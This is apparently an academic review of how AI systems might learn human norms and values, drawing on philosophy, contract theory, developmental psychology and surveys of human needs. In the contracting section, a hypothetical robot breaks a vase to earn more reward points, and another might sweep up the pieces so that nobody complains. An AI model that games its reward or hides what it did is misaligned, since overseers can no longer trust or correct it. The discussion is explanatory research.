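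### Where rules run out

When an arrow on a signpost points left, walkers turn left, but nothing about the painted shape prevents someone from reading it from tip to tail and turning right. The council could add a note saying "follow the pointed end", but a walker could misread that note too, and any further note explaining it. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) drew a paradox from such cases. Any action can be interpreted as following a given rule or as breaking it, so the rule seems not to determine which actions are correct.

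Yet people follow sign-posts every day. Wittgenstein concludes that grasping a rule cannot always require interpreting it. Walkers have learned to react to arrows in a certain way, as part of a regular custom of using sign-posts. When they run out of justifications, they can only answer, "This is simply what I do." He adds that people can communicate only if they agree in many of their judgments as well as in their definitions. He thinks an explorer in an unknown country would interpret its language by reference to "the common behaviour of mankind". That remark comes closest to value learning, because an explorer who knew nothing of how people commonly behave would have no basis for interpreting what they say.

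The argument does not show that machines cannot follow customs. It applies to every rule, including the rule for counting in twos, and many of Wittgenstein's own examples are number series, so if it ruled out machines following customs, it would also rule out their adding. An appeal to custom may not stop the regress either, since people could continue a custom in more than one way, just as they could read an arrow in more than one way. Wittgenstein's answer has two parts, training and an existing custom. A language model has had training of a sort, but his argument does not settle whether learning from the written traces of a custom counts as taking part in it.

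### Lawnmowers, first base and chess

The philosopher John Searle made a related argument about orders. *Social Rules and the Social Background* (Schmitz, 2013) discusses an example in which someone is ordered to cut a cake and runs over it with a lawnmower. That person has not carried out the order, although on Searle's view "cut" means the same thing for cakes as for grass. So something besides the meaning of the words must determine what counts as obeying. Adding "with a knife" helps a little, but the person could still reduce the cake to crumbs, or cut it before the birthday child has seen it. Searle calls the missing element the Background, which consists of abilities, habits and stances that are not themselves beliefs or rules.

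Searle uses baseball to explain how people can behave as rules require without consulting them. An experienced player who hits the ball runs to first base without thinking of the rule. Playing under the rules gave him habits that fit them, and these habits now produce the behaviour.

Schmitz sees a dilemma here. If Background abilities never show up in anything people consciously do, their contribution is mysterious. If they do show up there, the theory risks shrinking to the truism that people have abilities that depend on the brain. Schmitz's solution is to distinguish sensing that a stranger would help with directions from believing it, because the sense has a simpler content that doesn't require concepts.

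Either way, the argument counts against a machine that works from a stored list of rules, but much less against a neural network, which has no such list and learns its behavior by training on what people do and write. If a network did come to behave well, Searle's account of the ballplayer would be a fairly accurate description of how it happened.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher influenced by Martin Heidegger, argued that people cope with everyday situations as experts do, by seeing what the situation calls for, and that this skill is lost when programmers break it down into rules. He also predicted that no computer would ever beat a chess grandmaster. *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins, 2024) explains why that prediction failed. Dreyfus argued that grandmasters take in the whole board in a way they can't fully explain, while a computer can only work through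 possible moves, which multiply too fast for it to reach the end of the game. But computers could win without searching to the end, by looking a little further ahead than they did in Dreyfus's day and giving each position a rough score.

Dreyfus mistakenly inferred what a machine needs to play chess from how people play it, and the same inference about manners could be wrong for the same reason. However, later chess programs learned by playing millions of games against themselves and noting which moves led to victory. A household robot cannot learn how to behave at a funeral this way, because it cannot practice at millions of funerals and a funeral has no win or loss to learn from.

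### What the contract leaves out

Lawyers have long dealt with unwritten terms. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract. A complete contract would specify what a worker receives for every action in every circumstance, but people almost never manage to write one. They can't foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and courts can't check some of the conditions that matter. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in reward functions are routine and largely unavoidable.

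In an example from research on AI accidents, a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and after deployment a vase of water stands in its path. Suppose the robot earns one point per box and has an hour. The straight route takes 60 seconds per box and the detour takes 75. The robot knocks the vase over because it can then move 60 boxes, compared with 48 if it goes around. A designer who had thought of vases could have set a penalty for breaking one, but the robot would take the detour only if the penalty was more than 12 points.

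A human worker whose contract also pays by the box and doesn't mention vases walks around the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain this by what lawyers call implied terms. The robot has only its points to guide it, but the worker and her employer both know that other people would hold the breakage against her. Her employer might charge her for it or fire her, others might not hire her, and she might feel ashamed. She and her employer can also work out what the contract doesn't require, such as finishing the job after the employer has locked her out.

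Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that building a community's norms into the robot is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They show why by varying the example. The boxes may contain medical equipment that injured patients urgently need, so nobody cares about the vase. Or the vase may be sacred, and the patients may believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery. With the numbers above, a penalty of 20 points gives the right result for an ordinary vase and the wrong one in the emergency, while a penalty of 5 does the reverse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield would prefer a machine that can predict which actions the people around it would condemn, whatever their norms are, and that counts each such action as a loss. This is close to what later researchers call normative competence.

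They consider this a separate research problem from learning preferences, because a norm is a pattern in a group rather than something one person likes. The guest who declined cake, for example, chose partly by predicting what the others would think. A system that starts from her choices has the order backwards, because the norm had already helped shape them.

The analogy between robots and workers is weakest on punishment. The worker avoids the vase partly because she would suffer for breaking it, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield admit that fines and lost business are hard to carry over to machines. They propose an artificial counterpart to shame, a loss whenever the system predicts that people would judge its action wrongful. The wording matters because a robot that only tried to avoid complaints could sweep up the pieces before anyone came in. Communities also punish people for things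 that aren't wrong, such as befriending the wrong neighbours, and a robot that adopts local norms whatever they are would adopt those norms too.

The robot in the example also starts with no information except the points it earns, as reinforcement learning systems typically did in 2018. A language model planning the same job has already been trained on a great deal of writing about breakages and apologies.

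### What a machine has to represent about a norm

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to do or avoid some action in some context, where enough members of a community both follow the instruction and demand that others follow it. By this definition, queueing for coffee is a norm, but putting milk in it is only a widespread preference because people don't demand it of one another. They leave sanctions out of the definition because a community might keep a norm so well that nobody ever needed to enforce it.

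Norms depend heavily on context. When Malle and colleagues asked people what one should do in everyday scenes, such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms participants named applied to only one scene. Which norms apply can depend on the place, the time of day, the event, the people present and a robot's role.

Norms also vary in strength, from things people frown upon to things they forbid. Malle and colleagues suggest a scale on which 0 means prohibited, 0.5 optional and 1 required. The machine needs a separate estimate of how many members of the community follow the norm because people may, for example, keep insisting on something after most of them have stopped doing it. Community members also don't always agree on norms. For the eight leading norms in a scene, agreement ranged from 94% for the first to 21% for the eighth.

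A norm's strength matters most when norms conflict. If a bag starts smouldering in a library, a robot must either break the silence or fail to warn the readers. It should shout, because the norm of silence is weaker than the norm of warning people about danger. Malle and colleagues would have the machine keep the total weight of its violations as low as possible. This works in the library, but it assumes that all norms can be weighed on one scale, and people find some moral dilemmas hard because they doubt that.

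Watching people won't supply all this information. Obeying a prohibition usually produces no visible behavior. On a hot beach many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, but only standing in line follows a norm. An observer could tell the difference by noticing that each person would rather not wait, but this requires knowing what people want. Praise is little help because people aren't praised for queueing. A system that applied inverse reinforcement learning to a classroom might wrongly infer that the teacher keeps breaking the rules. Malle and colleagues therefore recommend giving the machine a starting set of norms for its role and community, then letting it learn more from instruction, observation and people's reactions.

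Each entry in this list pairs an action with a context. Malle and colleagues point out that a robot given the rule "if C then A" must still recognise when C holds and which form of A fits. So although the list resembles the one that the philosophers thought impossible, it leaves the recognition of contexts unwritten.

### Thick models of value

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) attribute the problem to how researchers represent values. They propose "thick models of value", structured representations that can include the reasons behind a value, its links to other values and the practices it belongs to. The structure limits what can count as a value, much as grammar limits what counts as a sentence, but it does not determine which values anyone should hold.

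They object to preferences mainly because a ranking leaves out the reasons behind it, and because economists need normative assumptions to clean up the data, for example by excluding choices made under addiction. Preferences also represent social meaning poorly. In some places people bow to show respect, and a model that explains bowing by a private reward for it misses that meaning.

One of their arguments, in a footnote, bears directly on value learning. There are infinitely many pairs of options that a system could ask someone to compare, so it has to choose a few. To find out whether a person values integrity, it might ask about telling a truth that hurts or keeping a promise under pressure. A system that didn't already understand integrity wouldn't know to ask these questions.

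Edelman and colleagues also criticise plain text, meaning written principles with no fixed structure. Suppose an AI system has instructions to "be helpful", and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. It could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving answers. Each response is helpful in some sense, and the instruction doesn't determine which to choose. Plain text can also contain slogans. People who write "Family Values" in a survey may be stating a considered position or showing which side they are on.

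Their most developed example is an interview method by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues. A language model asks people how ChatGPT should respond to someone such as a Christian girl considering an abortion. It then asks what they would pay attention to in making such a choice. Some people first wanted ChatGPT to tell the girl not to have an abortion because of the Bible, but said on reflection that they cared about whether she could consult trusted mentors with more life experience. Participants also judge whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another, and the researchers combine these judgments into a graph. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair.

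That figure measures whether people accept the procedure, not whether the interviews found their values or whether a system using the results would behave better. A believer who values obeying scripture for its own sake might say that the interview had replaced this value with something more agreeable. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

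Another weakness in their case against text is that a written document can also give reasons and set priorities. One of their own examples of what preferences leave out, that someone values honesty because it enables trust, is an English sentence. Wittgenstein's regress also applies to structured models as much as to sign-posts, since somebody has to read a graph of values correctly too. In the interview method, a language model does much of that reading. Thick models may well make a system's reasons easier to inspect and dispute, but they organise background knowledge more than they supply it.

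### Does it take a body, or a community?

Tacit knowledge is what people know but can't fully put into words. The sociologist Harry Collins holds that most human knowledge belongs to groups, and that individuals acquire it through socialisation, by being immersed in a group's life and talk. Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch use the term "polimorphic" for actions that call for different behaviour in different circumstances. Greeting can mean shaking hands with a bank manager, kissing an aunt or raising an eyebrow at a friend across a lecture hall. Committee members can vote by raising a hand, marking a paper or keeping quiet when the chair asks for objections, while at an auction raising a hand can be a bid. In slides for a talk, Collins concludes that computers won't match human performance until they are part of social life.

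This claim is about community, though people easily confuse it with a claim about bodies. Collins's own experience is evidence against the need to do the work physically. He spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists without being one, and twice passed tests in which he had to answer questions as if he were. He calls this ability to talk like a practitioner interactional expertise, and argues that fluency cannot require taking part physically because people with severe physical disabilities become fluent speakers. *Expertise revisited I* (2016) considers evidence that people with more practical involvement understand a field better, but notes that they also hear more of its talk. It still recommends that researchers treat physical immersion as necessary until they can show otherwise. Language models have no bodies but already predict people's judgments of everyday behaviour well, which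 makes the claim about bodies harder to defend.

Collins begins his case for community with the family, speculating that small children learn what truth is from parents who always call the same thing by the same name. Language models start with writing, which children encounter only at school, and they read everything at once, so fringe views differ from accepted ones only in how often they appear. Developers then correct the models using human ratings, which Collins regards as socialisation after the fact. He thinks a machine with a human-like moral sense would probably need something like an upbringing in a family.

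This argument fails if text preserves enough of what groups accept and reject, and to a large extent it does. People who write about cranks describe them as cranks. People also explain their customs to foreigners, complain about rude guests and apologise in letters. Text probably leaves out customs that nobody breaks or has to explain, and whatever people only say aloud.

*Large language models and scientific discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) describes how gravitational-wave physicists decided to ignore a paper from the fringe of their field, largely because of tacit knowledge built up in conversation within a closed group. A model that reads only publications can't draw on those conversations, or on a family's unspoken rule about a dead man's chair.

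Collins and Thorne are less convincing when they explain the models' successes. In 2023 ChatGPT failed an altered version of a famous probability puzzle about a game show, and a year or so later language models were solving it. Collins and Thorne attribute the improvement to new human writing about the altered puzzle or to manual corrections, not to better reasoning. They then invented another version, which models and people answered very differently, and predicted that the models would soon catch up in the same way. Unless someone checks the models' training data, this explanation fits both failure and success. If models solved new puzzles before anyone had written about them, that would be evidence against it.

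A fair test would therefore use unwritten customs, such as a newly formed choir's, and everyone would state their predictions beforehand. One model would get everything the members had written, another would also get recordings of their conversations, and a third would join in and receive corrections. Members would then question the models and one another without knowing who was answering. If the model with only the written material passed as a member as often as real members did, the strong claim would be false. If only the model that had joined in passed, Collins would be right about community, and a body would be unnecessary. If all three failed but a person who had only listened by telephone passed, it would remain unclear whether the models failed because they lacked a body or because they lacked a childhood.

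## Studies of children: what is present early and what is learned from others

Children start with no idea of manners and reliably grow into people who can visit a mourning family without giving offence. Psychologists have studied this process closely enough to say roughly what infants can do before anyone teaches them and what children later learn from the people around them.

### What infants seem to know

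Spelke and Kinzler (2007) argue in *Core knowledge* that the mind starts with a few separate systems of knowledge. One deals with objects, which move as connected wholes along unbroken paths and push other things only by touching them. Another deals with agents, who pursue goals and tend to take efficient routes to them. A third deals with approximate number and a fourth with the geometry of the surroundings. They also suggest there may be a fifth system, for telling likely social partners from outsiders.

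Each system has its own limits, which help researchers recognise it at different ages and in other species. Infants can keep track of about three objects at a time. At six months they can tell two large quantities apart if one is twice the other, such as 8 dots and 16. Adults can do so when the ratio is as small as 1.15, or about 20 dots and 23.

Infants can't answer questions, so researchers measure where they look and for how long. In a common version of the method, researchers repeat an event until the infant's attention falls to a preset level, then change something. If the infant looks longer again, it has noticed the change.

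Amanda Woodward used this method in an experiment that Spelke and Kinzler cite as evidence for the agent system. Infants watched a hand reach for one of two toys, say a ball rather than a bear, until they lost interest. Woodward then swapped the toys' positions. The hand now either took a new path to the ball or followed the old path, which led to the bear. Infants looked longer when it went for the bear, although they had already seen that movement many times. They had apparently interpreted the reach as an attempt to get the ball. They did not respond this way when a rod made the same movements.

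Kinzler and Spelke tested the proposed fifth system more simply, by measuring where infants looked. Six-month-olds from English-speaking homes watched films of two bilingual women, one speaking English and the other Spanish. The women then appeared side by side, smiling and silent, and the infants tended to look longer at the one who had spoken English. Each woman had spoken English to half the infants and Spanish to the other half, so a preference for one woman's face can't explain the result.

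A long look shows that an infant has noticed a difference, but not how the infant interprets it. In the bilingual experiment, the infants may have regarded the English speaker as a member of their own group, or they may just have found her more familiar.

### The dispute over innateness

Spelke and Kinzler believe evolution supplied these systems. Newborn infants and newly hatched chicks show some of the object abilities before they have seen anything. Monkeys follow the same principles and can track about four objects. The Pirahã, an Amazonian people whose language reportedly has no number words beyond two, can track only as many objects as other people can.

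This evidence is strongest for objects and weaker for social partners, where Spelke and Kinzler's examples involve a good deal of learning. Three-month-olds look longer at faces of their own race, but Israeli infants from African families living among mostly white people show no consistent preference. Newborns prefer their native language, which they heard in the womb. Infants may be born inclined to prefer familiar people, but they learn from experience who is familiar.

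*Early social-cognitive development as a dynamic developmental system* puts more weight on interaction throughout development. It argues that helping develops through children's interactions with their caregivers, and reports that children whose caregivers encourage and praise them more early in the second year tend to help more, both then and later.

A developer doesn't have to settle this dispute. A machine that needs a grasp of objects and agents could have it built in or learn it from video. It matters more whether core knowledge includes any values.

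### Whether any of it is moral

Spelke (2013) suggests, while labeling the idea speculative, that children build moral evaluation by combining their knowledge of agents with a separate system for the social world. They would thus construct morality from core knowledge, much as they construct counting from their rough sense of number. The list of core systems has since grown, and *Précis of What Babies Know* lists at least six, covering places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry, but still not morality.

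The system for social partners could even be a hindrance, because a developer who copied it into a machine would also copy the beginnings of prejudice. Spelke and Kinzler suspect that the most serious errors arising from core knowledge come from dividing people into "us" and "them", and they mention the wartime ban on speaking German in public in the United States.

The best-known evidence for an inborn moral sense comes from *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, 2007). Infants watched a puppet show in which a wooden climber with eyes tried and failed to get up a hill. One character pushed it up from below and another pushed it back down. When an experimenter then offered the infants both characters, all 12 of the six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. If the infants had chosen at random, the first result would occur about once in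 4,000 experiments and the second about once in 480.

The characters had done nothing to the infants themselves. The researchers, quoted by the science journalist Jason Goldman, argue that the infants' choices therefore had at least one crucial component of real moral judgement, because the infants were assessing, as unaffected third parties, what one character did to another.

Critics replied that infants might simply like how the climber bounced at the top of the hill after the helper's push. Hamlin (2015) responded with evidence that the climber's gaze mattered instead. Infants preferred the helper when the climber's eyes stayed fixed on the top of the hill, which made its goal easier to see.

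ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same infant experiment together, then repeated the hill study on a far larger scale, with the analysis planned in advance. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reports that 37 laboratories tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months, of whom 567 met the criteria for the analysis. Among those who saw the climber, 49.34% chose the helper. In a comparison condition, the characters pushed a lifeless object, and 55.85% of infants chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50%, and the two figures did not differ reliably from each other.

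About 300 infants saw the version with the climber, so the margin of error is about six percentage points either way. A true preference near the original 93% is therefore not credible for this set-up, but infants could still have a small preference or develop one later.

Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, defend the broader claim. They point out that researchers have found preferences for helpers using other stories, materials and measures, and that pooled analyses that include failed replications still find a preference overall. Pooled analyses can overstate the preference, however, because small studies with striking results are easier to publish than small studies without them.

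In the paper's own three experiments, 141 eleven-month-olds watched online as puppets either returned a lost ball or took it away. When the puppets behaved consistently, infants looked longer at the helper. When one act in five broke the pattern, the evidence for this preference was mixed, and when the inconsistent act came first, the preference disappeared. A learner would need to keep track of someone's character despite an occasional unkind act, because people in most families are sometimes unkind.

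Even newborns may respond to helping. In *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* (Geraci, 2025), five-day-olds saw two looping videos side by side. They looked longer at approaching than at avoiding, and longer at helping than at hindering, but only when the figures interacted socially. The three experiments involved 90 newborns in total, according to UBC Psychology's *Kindness counts*. At five days, a longer look could mean approval, or that some kinds of movement hold their attention better.

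Infants who do respond to helping may be taking it as a sign that two individuals are close, rather than judging the helper's character. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* notes that many earlier results also fit this reading. For example, a child who sees a woman pick up a boy's ball might conclude that she is his mother without concluding that she is kind.

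The replication removes the best-known evidence for an inborn moral core and leaves a weaker case spread over many smaller studies. Even if that case holds up, an inborn core would provide little of what a value learner needs. A preference for helpers, taken alone, would favour someone who helps a burglar, because it doesn't take into account whether the goal is good.

### How children pick up rules

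By the age of three, children tell others off for breaking rules, which is more demanding than preferring nice puppets. In *The Sources of Normativity*, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) invented games with made-up names and had a puppet called Max play them wrongly.

In one game, called "daxing", a block painted half red and half blue served as a die. Players could put a block through a matching hole in a foam wall only when the die showed blue. After 24 three-year-olds had learned the game, Max arrived. On some turns he said he was going to dax too, and on others he said he wasn't going to dax and would rather build. Each time he then built with the blocks, which was a mistake only when he had said he would dax.

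The children protested much more when Max had said he was playing. The average difference between the two conditions was about one and a half times its standard deviation across children. For protests in explicitly normative words, such as "It does not go like this!", the difference was about one standard deviation. Two-year-olds playing simpler games also objected more to mistakes, but mostly by telling Max what to do rather than saying what was right.

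Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, caution that such protests could have more than one explanation. Max's announcement creates an expectation as well as an obligation, so a child might object because Max isn't doing what he said he would. The three-year-olds' normative wording makes this explanation less likely for them, but the two-year-olds rarely used such wording, so it is weaker evidence about why they protested.

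In the daxing game, an adult had explained the rules. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016) tested whether three-year-olds would infer a rule that nobody had mentioned. In their second experiment, an adult pulled junk out of a rubbish bag, laughed at it, and did something pointless with it, such as pushing a damaged snail shell across the table with a piece of wood. A puppet that had been "asleep" then moved the shell in a slightly different way.

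The 48 children were divided evenly among three versions. The adult showed the action to the child, performed it deliberately at another table while the child happened to be watching, or did it by accident and said "Oops!" A first experiment, with another 48 children, used the adult's own bag and included some purpose-made tools. Each child saw four such scenes.

| How the adult performed the action | Scenes with protest, out of four: adult's own bag | Scenes with protest, out of four: rubbish bag |
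|---|---|---|
| Showed it to the child | 1.56 | 0.94 |
| Did it deliberately, without addressing the child | 1.13 | 0.81 |
| Did it by accident | 0.38 | 0.19 |

With the rubbish bag, children who had just happened to see the deliberate action objected in about one scene in five, compared with one in twenty after an accident. Most children let most scenes pass, so "children infer norms from a single action" describes only a tendency. Some may have been too shy to object. Schmidt and colleagues had already excluded the few children who never corrected the puppet in the warm-up, so a sample that included them might have protested even less.

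Schmidt and colleagues observe that the children inferred what everyone should do from what someone did. That inference requires an extra premise, and a value learner needs the same kind. The children seem to assume, roughly, that a deliberate action with no obvious purpose shows how the thing is done. This assumption lets them learn a custom after seeing it once, but it also led them to defend one way of pushing a snail shell as the proper way.

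### Copying the useless parts

A related tendency is over-imitation, in which a learner copies parts of others' behaviour that serve no purpose and that no norm requires. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* recounts how Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten demonstrated it with a puzzle box. An adult pushed a stick into a hole in the top of the box, then used the stick in another hole to get a reward. When the box was transparent, so that the first step visibly did nothing, chimpanzees skipped that step, but three- and four-year-old children carefully carried out both.

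Researchers have since found over-imitation in several cultures and in adults, but not in other primates, according to *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*. Some AI agents that learn by watching others also over-imitate. In people, over-imitation may be sensible, since many customs look as pointless to a newcomer as putting the stick in the top hole. Clinking glasses has no practical effect, for example, so a child who copied only useful actions would not learn how to make a toast.

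Psychologists disagree about why people copy unnecessary steps. On one account, people assume that anything a demonstrator does on purpose helps cause the result, and they drop the unnecessary steps later. *Social Learning in the Real-World* supports this with high rates of copying among adults who didn't know they were in a study and had no social contact with the demonstrator. On another account, people copy to belong. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* describes children as selective, copying in different ways depending on whether they are learning a practical skill or a convention. Each account could be true on different occasions. The difference would matter for a machine, because a system that mistook a convention for a causal step would drop the convention once it found a quicker way to the same result.

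### Two kinds of rule

Children do not treat every rule they learn as equally binding. Elliot Turiel, Judith Smetana and others interviewed young children about different kinds of rules, typically asking whether an act would still be wrong if a teacher allowed it. Preschool children tend to say that hitting would still be wrong, but that a rule about where to sit could change. In Rakoczy and colleagues' summary, children treat conventional rules as easier to change and more dependent on context than moral ones.

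This distinction matters for a system that learns norms from sanctions. Hitting a guest and sitting in the wrong chair may both produce a shocked silence, and the system couldn't tell from the silence which rule the family could suspend. Children can also see that the guest is hurt. A machine would need comparable knowledge of human needs, or text in which people explain why they object.

The boundary between the two kinds of rule is also less clear in everyday life than in interviews. A neighbour may think covering the mirrors is a custom the widow could drop, while the widow may think no one has the authority to drop it. A learner that knows both kinds of rule exist still has to find out which kind each person considers a given rule to be.

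### Core knowledge in multimodal models

Multimodal language models take in images or video as well as text, so researchers can give them picture versions of tasks from developmental psychology. In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,503 multiple-choice questions about 12 abilities and gave them to 230 models. One question, for example, tests whether a model understands that hidden objects continue to exist. Someone hides a ball under one of several cups and shuffles the cups, and the model has to say where the ball is.

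The models did worst on abilities that children acquire early. These are the percentages of correct answers for people and two OpenAI models. GPT-4o answers directly, while o1 reasons at length first.

| Ability | People | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing that hidden objects still exist | 88 | 53 | 57 |
| Working out what someone else can see | 92 | 43 | 55 |
| Predicting how physical things behave | 92 | 59 | 75 |
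| Working out what someone wants | 82 | 85 | 88 |
| Using tools to reach a goal | 92 | 97 | 98 |
| All 12 abilities | 87 | 69 | 75 |

As models got larger, they improved less on most of the early abilities than on the later ones, and they got worse at working out what others can see. Li and colleagues also compared models trained to reason step by step with similar models that weren't, and found no reliable difference for 10 of the 12 abilities.

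To check whether right answers reflected understanding, Li and colleagues altered 45 of the items so that the same question had the opposite answer. For instance, a bridge in a photograph may look narrower in the distance when it isn't, but in an altered picture it really would narrow. Some models, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals and worse than chance on the altered versions, which suggests that they were relying on familiar patterns. Almost no models did equally well on both. But a short explanation of the concept before the question raised average accuracy by over 6%, so models sometimes had relevant knowledge that they failed to use.

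The labels "early" and "late" come from the stages of the psychologist Jean Piaget, who placed much of a child's understanding later than Spelke does. Li and colleagues class understanding intentions as a late ability, but Woodward's infants seemed to recognise a simple goal before their first birthday. If recognising goals counts as core knowledge, these models were good at the part of it that matters most for value learning. Unlike the infant experiments, the questions use words and answer options, and the people in the comparison were adults.

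The scores are out of date because the newest models tested are from early 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Even among the tested models, o1 scored 17 points higher than GPT-4o on physical prediction and 12 points higher on working out what others can see, so their failures are weak evidence that current models would fail in the same way. The more lasting result is that a model could be better than people at identifying what someone wants but much worse at identifying where the ball went.

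### Seeing a goal and knowing what it means

Suppose a man walks into the mourning house and takes the dead husband's coat off its hook. Core knowledge is enough to see that he wanted the coat and took a direct route to it, so even a six-month-old might understand that much. But his reach would look the same whether he was a son who wanted to wear something of his father's to the funeral, a brother who had decided that the widow should start clearing up, or a thief who had found the house through a death notice. To tell these apart, and to know which of them to stop, the household robot needs background knowledge about families, mourning and property.

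Children acquire this background knowledge largely from other people, but a machine may not have to learn it the same way. Assuming that it must would repeat Dreyfus's mistake about chess. Children have to learn customs from the people around them because they can't yet read, and they learn customs after they learn about objects and agents partly because their bodies and brains are still growing. A language model starts with more written explanations of human behaviour than anyone could read in a lifetime. The order can also differ, since the multimodal models could interpret people's intentions without reliably understanding hidden objects.

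Studies of children establish that a learner can pick up a norm from very few examples if it makes strong assumptions about what deliberate behaviour means and has people to correct it when those assumptions are wrong. A machine could start from different assumptions and get some of its corrections from text.

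## Surveys of human needs and social norms

Some of what children learn from the people around them holds almost everywhere, and some only in their own town or family. A system that learns the values of strangers has to distinguish between the two. Researchers can survey norms by asking people in many countries whether, for example, it is acceptable to sing on a bus. Needs are harder to survey because people can lack something they need without knowing it.

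### What counts as a need

Theories of need list many of the same needs but use different tests for what counts as one. Abraham Maslow used motivation as the test in *A Theory of Human Motivation* (1943), describing needs as drives that dominate a person until they are satisfied and then fade. Once a starving man has eaten enough, he stops thinking about food and starts to worry about his safety, friends and reputation. On this account, a need is a powerful want, and an AI system could discover needs by watching what people pursue.

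In *A Theory of Human Need* (1991), Len Doyal and Ian Gough define needs as whatever people must have to avoid serious harm, by which they mean being unable to take part in the life of their society. By this definition, a smoker can crave cigarettes without needing them, and a diabetic needs insulin even if they have never heard of it.

The economist Manfred Max-Neef argued in *Human Scale Development* (1991) that needs are few and the same in every culture, but that cultures differ in their satisfiers, the things people use to meet those needs. A satisfier for one need can damage others, as when an overprotective family keeps a child safe at the expense of the child's freedom and identity. A robot that watched a grieving widow day and night could harm her in the same way.

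Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) lists the capabilities people need to live with dignity. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something, which a person may choose not to use. For example, someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but the person who is fasting can choose to eat.

Richard Ryan and Edward Deci's self-determination theory covers only psychological needs, which it defines as things people do measurably worse without, whether or not they value them. Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2015) tested this with about a thousand young adults in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. Those with more autonomy, competence and close relationships reported greater well-being, regardless of how strongly they said they wanted these things.

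| Theory | What is on the list | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Maslow | Bodily needs, safety, love, esteem, self-actualisation | Lower needs usually come first, with exceptions |
| Doyal and Gough | Physical health and autonomy, served by eleven more specific needs such as housing, security in childhood and basic education | The two basic needs explain why the other eleven matter |
| Max-Neef | Subsistence, protection, affection, understanding, participation, idleness, creation, identity, freedom | None, except that subsistence comes first |
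| Nussbaum | Ten capabilities, including bodily health, emotions, play, affiliation and control over one's surroundings | None, and plenty of one does not make up for lacking another |
| Self-determination theory | Autonomy, competence, relatedness | None |

Maslow's test is the least useful for value learning, since a system that observes behaviour already gets evidence about what drives people. The other theories add something that behaviour may not show, but they also rely on normative assumptions that no survey can supply, such as that serious harm is bad or that people are owed a life with dignity.

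### Whether needs come in order

In *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World* (2011), Louis Tay and Ed Diener tested the idea that human needs have an order. They used answers that the polling company Gallup collected from 60,865 people in 123 countries between 2005 and 2010. The short, concrete questions covered money for food and shelter, safety when walking alone, people to count on in trouble, respectful treatment, learning something, and choosing how to spend one's time. Tay and Diener compared the answers with people's overall ratings of their lives and the good and bad feelings they reported.

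In all regions of the world, people who had more of their needs met reported greater well-being. Food and shelter were most closely linked to how people rated their lives, while company and respect were most closely linked to how often they felt good. Each need was linked to well-being largely regardless of whether the others were met. For example, people who were short of food still tended to feel better if they had friends.

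This counts against a strict hierarchy of needs, though Maslow himself allowed exceptions. Gallup questioned each person only once, so the data don't show what would happen to a particular person who gained a friend or lost a house. Contented people may also be quicker to notice that others treat them with respect. Still, the data don't support a robot following the hierarchy so strictly that it keeps visitors away from the widow until she has eaten.

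### What needs tell a value learner

Knowledge of human needs helps a system rank wants that look alike in the data. Suppose a man asks an AI assistant to clear his week so that he can work overtime, and his calendar holds a dialysis session, football with friends and a haircut. He has kept all three kinds of appointment for a year, so his behaviour gives no reason to treat them differently. An assistant that knows about needs would check with him before cancelling the dialysis. It would cancel the football this week, but would bring it up if he were still missing it months later, because a lack of company harms people gradually.

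Knowledge of human needs also helps with harms that people don't mention. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), the economist Amartya Sen discussed a health survey from 1944 in Singur, near Calcutta, a year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, but only about one widow in forty did. Sen thought the widows had learned to expect so little that they no longer considered their own ill health worth reporting. A value learner that relied on what people say would have concluded that the widowers needed medical care more than the widows did.

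Knowledge of human needs can also make an AI system paternalistic. A system that assigns high confidence to its model of what people need may override their choice to fast, keep a vow or pursue a dangerous hobby. Nussbaum's distinction between having an opportunity and using it is a partial safeguard, because a system that applies it would keep food available without making anyone eat.

### Rating behaviours in situations

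The standard method for surveying everyday norms dates from Price and Bouffard (1974), *Behavioral appropriateness and situational constraint as dimensions of social behavior*. In that study, 52 undergraduates rated how appropriate each of 15 behaviours was in each of 15 situations, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The behaviours came from diaries that students had kept for a day, and included talking, kissing, belching, fighting and crying. The situations ranged from church to a football game.

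The result is a grid of 225 average ratings. The average across a row shows how acceptable a behaviour is in general, and the average down a column shows how much a situation allows. Ratings also depended considerably on the specific pairing of behaviour and situation. For example, a system given only the general rules that people seldom approve of crying and that funerals are strict would wrongly conclude that mourners should not cry. *The Taxonomic Classification of Behaviors and Situations*, a companion study, sorted situations and behaviours into four groups each and found that some groups of behaviour suited only certain groups of situations.

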